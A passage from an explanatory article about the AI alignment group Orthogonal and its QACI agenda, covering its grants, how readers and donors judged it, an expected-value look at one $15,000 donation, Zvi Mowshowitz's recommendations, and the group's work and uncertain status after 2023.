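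All of these sums are grants that SFF and Lightspeed intended to make, not recorded payments. The table doesn't show when the money reached Ashgro, whether all of it did, or how Orthogonal spent it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which covers most of the next round's grants, doesn't list Orthogonal, but that doesn't establish whether Orthogonal applied.

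## How readers and donors judged Orthogonal

The April 2023 announcement drew many votes on LessWrong but almost no discussion. In early 2025, the site's *Organization Updates* index showed it with 216 points and four comments. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, announced itself six weeks later and got 217 points and eleven comments. The two announcements were about equally popular, though the points don't show how many people voted, because votes from established users count for more.

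Three readers commented on Leake's post, and a fourth comment is a standard notice about the site's annual review. One reader was delighted by the line about being the research that other people are buying time for. Another had given money. The third was sad about the lack of response and suspected that Orthogonal's posts seemed to need a sophisticated technical reply, which few people could write. This reader had no technical comments either, but thought the world badly needed such research and that Leake's earlier posts were enough to justify funding it.

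The technical barrier probably put some people off, but short announcements often get few comments anyway.

| Announcement | Date | Reading time | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | April 2021 | 1 minute | 178 | 6 |
| Epoch | June 2022 | 2 minutes | 97 | 2 |
| Orthogonal | April 2023 | 1 minute | 216 | 4 |
| Apollo Research | May 2023 | 8 minutes | 217 | 11 |
| Timaeus | October 2023 | 4 minutes | 188 | 15 |

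Orthogonal has the most points per comment, at 54, followed by Epoch, which studies trends in AI, at about 49. Apollo and Timaeus drew more discussion. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers are donors, Leake's copy of the announcement got 38 points and no comments.

Readers had more to say about the May 2023 post, which set out a plan they could criticize. A forum user called the gears to ascension asked there whether people had critiques they weren't writing down. At least one person replied directly, praising the habit of working backward from a good outcome and then asking for easier test cases. Other readers in the thread raised many of the objections to formal goals.

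One reader questioned whether the research was needed, doubting that a single great "alignment problem" remained unsolved. This reader thought a combination of existing methods could work if the economic incentives and the security of the world's computer infrastructure were right. On that view, donors should fund better institutions and ordinary engineering, and Orthogonal could succeed at its mathematics without helping much.

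### The $15,000 donation

The reader who gave money had at first dismissed Orthogonal, guessing that its worldview was too close to MIRI's and that it would give up or reach a dead end for similar reasons. The gears to ascension prodded the reader to look closer. After reading the more important posts, the reader felt "more confused" and still saw "a pretty low chance of making a difference", but donated $15,000 because the reader thought enough of the ideas were unique to be worth pursuing.

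The donor was probably Peter McCluskey, a stock market speculator who has long been involved in transhumanist communities. His public giving history includes a December donation to Orthogonal, as well as gifts for longevity research, forecasting and climate work.

A small chance can justify a gift if success would be valuable enough. On average, the gift is worth the value of success multiplied by the amount the gift raises its probability. Suppose Orthogonal had a 1 percent chance of success, and $15,000 contributed a proportional share of that chance. The gift is about 2 percent of the money that funders intended for Orthogonal in 2023, so it would raise the probability of success by about 1 in 5,000. If success lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of today's 8 billion people on average, and the gift would save about 16,000 of them, at less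 than a dollar each.

All of these inputs are invented, and almost any project that claims to prevent extinction would look like a bargain by this calculation. Even if the chance of success were a thousand times smaller, the gift would still save 16 people at under $1,000 each. It is more useful to compare Orthogonal with other groups trying to prevent the same catastrophe. V is roughly the same for all of them, so to justify the gift, the donor has to believe that a dollar raises the chance of success at least as much at Orthogonal as elsewhere.

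This helps explain why the donor changed their mind. If Orthogonal were a copy of MIRI, it would probably fail for the same reasons, so funding both would add little to the chance that somebody succeeds. A group with different ideas might succeed where MIRI fails, even if its own chance is low. The donor's confusion also fits, because someone who can no longer predict why a project will fail has less reason to rule it out, though no particular reason to expect it to work.

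The argument also depends on the extra money making a difference. If the December gift is the one the donor described, it came at least several months after the much larger grants from Jaan Tallinn, by which time Orthogonal no longer depended on small donors. The gift would mostly have let the group keep going for longer, which helps only if the later work is as promising as the earlier work.

Finally, failure has to be fairly harmless. Orthogonal worried about discovering ideas that would help people build dangerous AI. If a gift raises the chance of a harmful discovery by Δq, and the harm is as large as the benefit of success, the gift does more harm than good when Δq exceeds Δp. When Δp is as small as 1 in 5,000, it is hard to be sure that Δq isn't larger. Orthogonal's caution about publishing reduces this risk but probably can't remove it.

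### Zvi's recommendations and the replies

The most prominent published endorsement came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who recommended Orthogonal to donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) and *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). In both years he rated its funding need "Medium" and his confidence "High". He defined a medium need as one that between about $250,000 and $2 million could plausibly cover in full, and high confidence as knowing enough to be confident that the group was at least a good pick.

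Zvi's second rating was not a forecast of success, since he called Orthogonal a long shot. He also gave high confidence to three of the other six groups in his 2025 category for mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations, including the Topos Institute, whose work he expected would probably amount to nothing. He thought such bets were worthwhile because few people were making them and real progress would be extremely valuable. He would also prefer the most powerful AI to be built on something easier to direct than large language models. But he worried that theorists might write papers that nobody read or acted on.

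He argued that Orthogonal's work might matter if it succeeded, and that only a handful of groups had any chance at all. He also reported that his sources were "not as enthusiastic as they once were", but did not explain who they were or what had changed. The 2025 entry repeats this text almost word for word. Its main addition is a sentence associating Orthogonal with Eliezer Yudkowsky's older view that AI abilities are likely to jump quickly and most approaches to alignment are hopeless. The repetition suggests that he did not look closely at the group again in 2025, and he warned readers that he had too little time to investigate most candidates seriously.

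Zvi also disclosed that he had funded Orthogonal before, but didn't say how. He was an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds in 2021, before Orthogonal existed, and in 2024, when Orthogonal wasn't on the published list of most of the grants. He may have funded it through the platform Manifund, where he also directed grants, or played some part in the 2023 grants. If he helped decide the 2023 grants, they and his recommendations partly reflect the same judgment, so they aren't two independent opinions.

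In the comments on the 2024 guide, readers disagreed about whether Orthogonal's members were competent. One seconded the recommendation, vouched for the people running the group and hoped to work there someday. Another "un-seconded" it. This reader had once followed the work closely, believing it contained insights they were missing, but lost interest after concluding that the members were "extremely confused about basic math", to the point of not knowing what expected value was. In retrospect, the reader had learned little from the work. The criticism concerned 2023 or earlier, and the critic acknowledged that things might have changed. Someone replied that things had changed greatly for the better, and compared the group's peculiarities to shorthand notes and customized software settings, which make sense to the people who use them but slow everyone else down.

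QACI ranks actions by expected value, their average score weighted by probability, so a group that didn't understand expected value would have a serious problem. The critic gave no example, and the charge is hard to take literally, at least for Leake. In a forum exchange about QACI, Leake correctly explained why the AI should weigh an action across all hypotheses, not just the most likely one.

Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent. Action A scores 0.6 under the first and 0 under the other two, while action B scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. A is better under the most likely hypothesis, but B has a higher expected value across all three, 0.74 compared with 0.24.

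A milder version of the criticism is more plausible, because Leake has written "I am, in fact, bad at math" and described some of the later formulas as mostly pseudomath. The reply about private shorthand may well be accurate too, but it doesn't offer donors much reassurance, because if outsiders can't easily follow the notation, they will find it hard to tell an unusual style from a mistake.

Most of Orthogonal's public supporters had some connection to it. On Leake's donation page, Nicholas Kross calls Orthogonal the best alignment group then active and vouches for its members "from personal experience". Kross also says its culture protects it from the usual failures of alignment organizations, but doesn't name those failures. The page also lists Devin Kalish as a donor, without comment. The reader who regretted the lack of comments on the announcement had talked with Leake, and the person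 who defended the group in 2024 had dealt with its members.

The praise still has some value despite these connections. Zvi advises donors to use what they know first-hand, since large funders have often already taken the opportunities that look good to everyone. But friends and people who hope to become colleagues also have reasons to judge generously. The $15,000 donor's view is therefore particularly useful. That donor apparently had no such connection, started out skeptical, and changed course after reading the work, while still expecting Orthogonal to fail.

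### Work and status after 2023

The main public research after 2023 is Leake's *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* (2024). A prior is the set of weights an AI gives to hypotheses before it sees evidence. QACI gives weight to simple programs, and some of these might contain hostile minds that try to steer the AI's conclusions. Leake proposed building the prior from a person's beliefs instead.

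The person would make statements about the world, mathematics and their own likely behavior, and the AI would infer the rest of their beliefs from these. The rules would make those beliefs more consistent, but not perfectly so, because a perfectly consistent reasoner would already be certain of every provable mathematical truth. A real person may know that 7 × 8 is 56 without knowing whether a particular twenty-digit multiplication is correct. Leake also wanted to limit how much information the person's beliefs contain and how much they change from one second to the next.

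Leake presented this as a sketch and raised a serious doubt about it. If the AI has to consider many rules of inference and favor the simple ones, it may end up weighing programs by their simplicity again. A reader asked whether the scheme would fail if the person was a poor judge of some important subject, and hoped that several established theorists would comment.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes QACI among the agendas with public output that year, most likely because of this post. The 2025 edition has no separate heading for QACI, but this is only weak evidence that work had stopped. The surveyors spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they would easily miss a group that keeps its posts unlisted by default.

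In April 2026, the newest post on Leake's public list was the epistemic-state proposal. The list may be incomplete, because Leake has mentioned unlisting some posts after people were careless with dangerous information. Leake also mentioned a second version of QACI, which would have identified the user as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer, but later considered it superseded by the epistemic-state idea. When someone suggested using current AI models to help write a formal goal, Leake replied that people should first try by hand, because "it feels like we've barely tried". The remark is striking because Leake founded Orthogonal to do exactly that, but it also means that Leake did not regard the approach as exhausted.

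No public statement confirms whether Orthogonal was still operating in late 2026. Leake's forum profile still named Orthogonal in March 2026, but people often leave old profiles unchanged. Zvi's 2025 guide treated the group as active and gave a contact address for donors. The 2023 grants could have funded a small team until about 2027. Orthogonal may be a very small group that works privately, but it seems somewhat more likely that it stopped without announcing it. Its appeal still describes its plans of April 2023, and even a secretive group would have good reason to update it if it wanted donations and new researchers.
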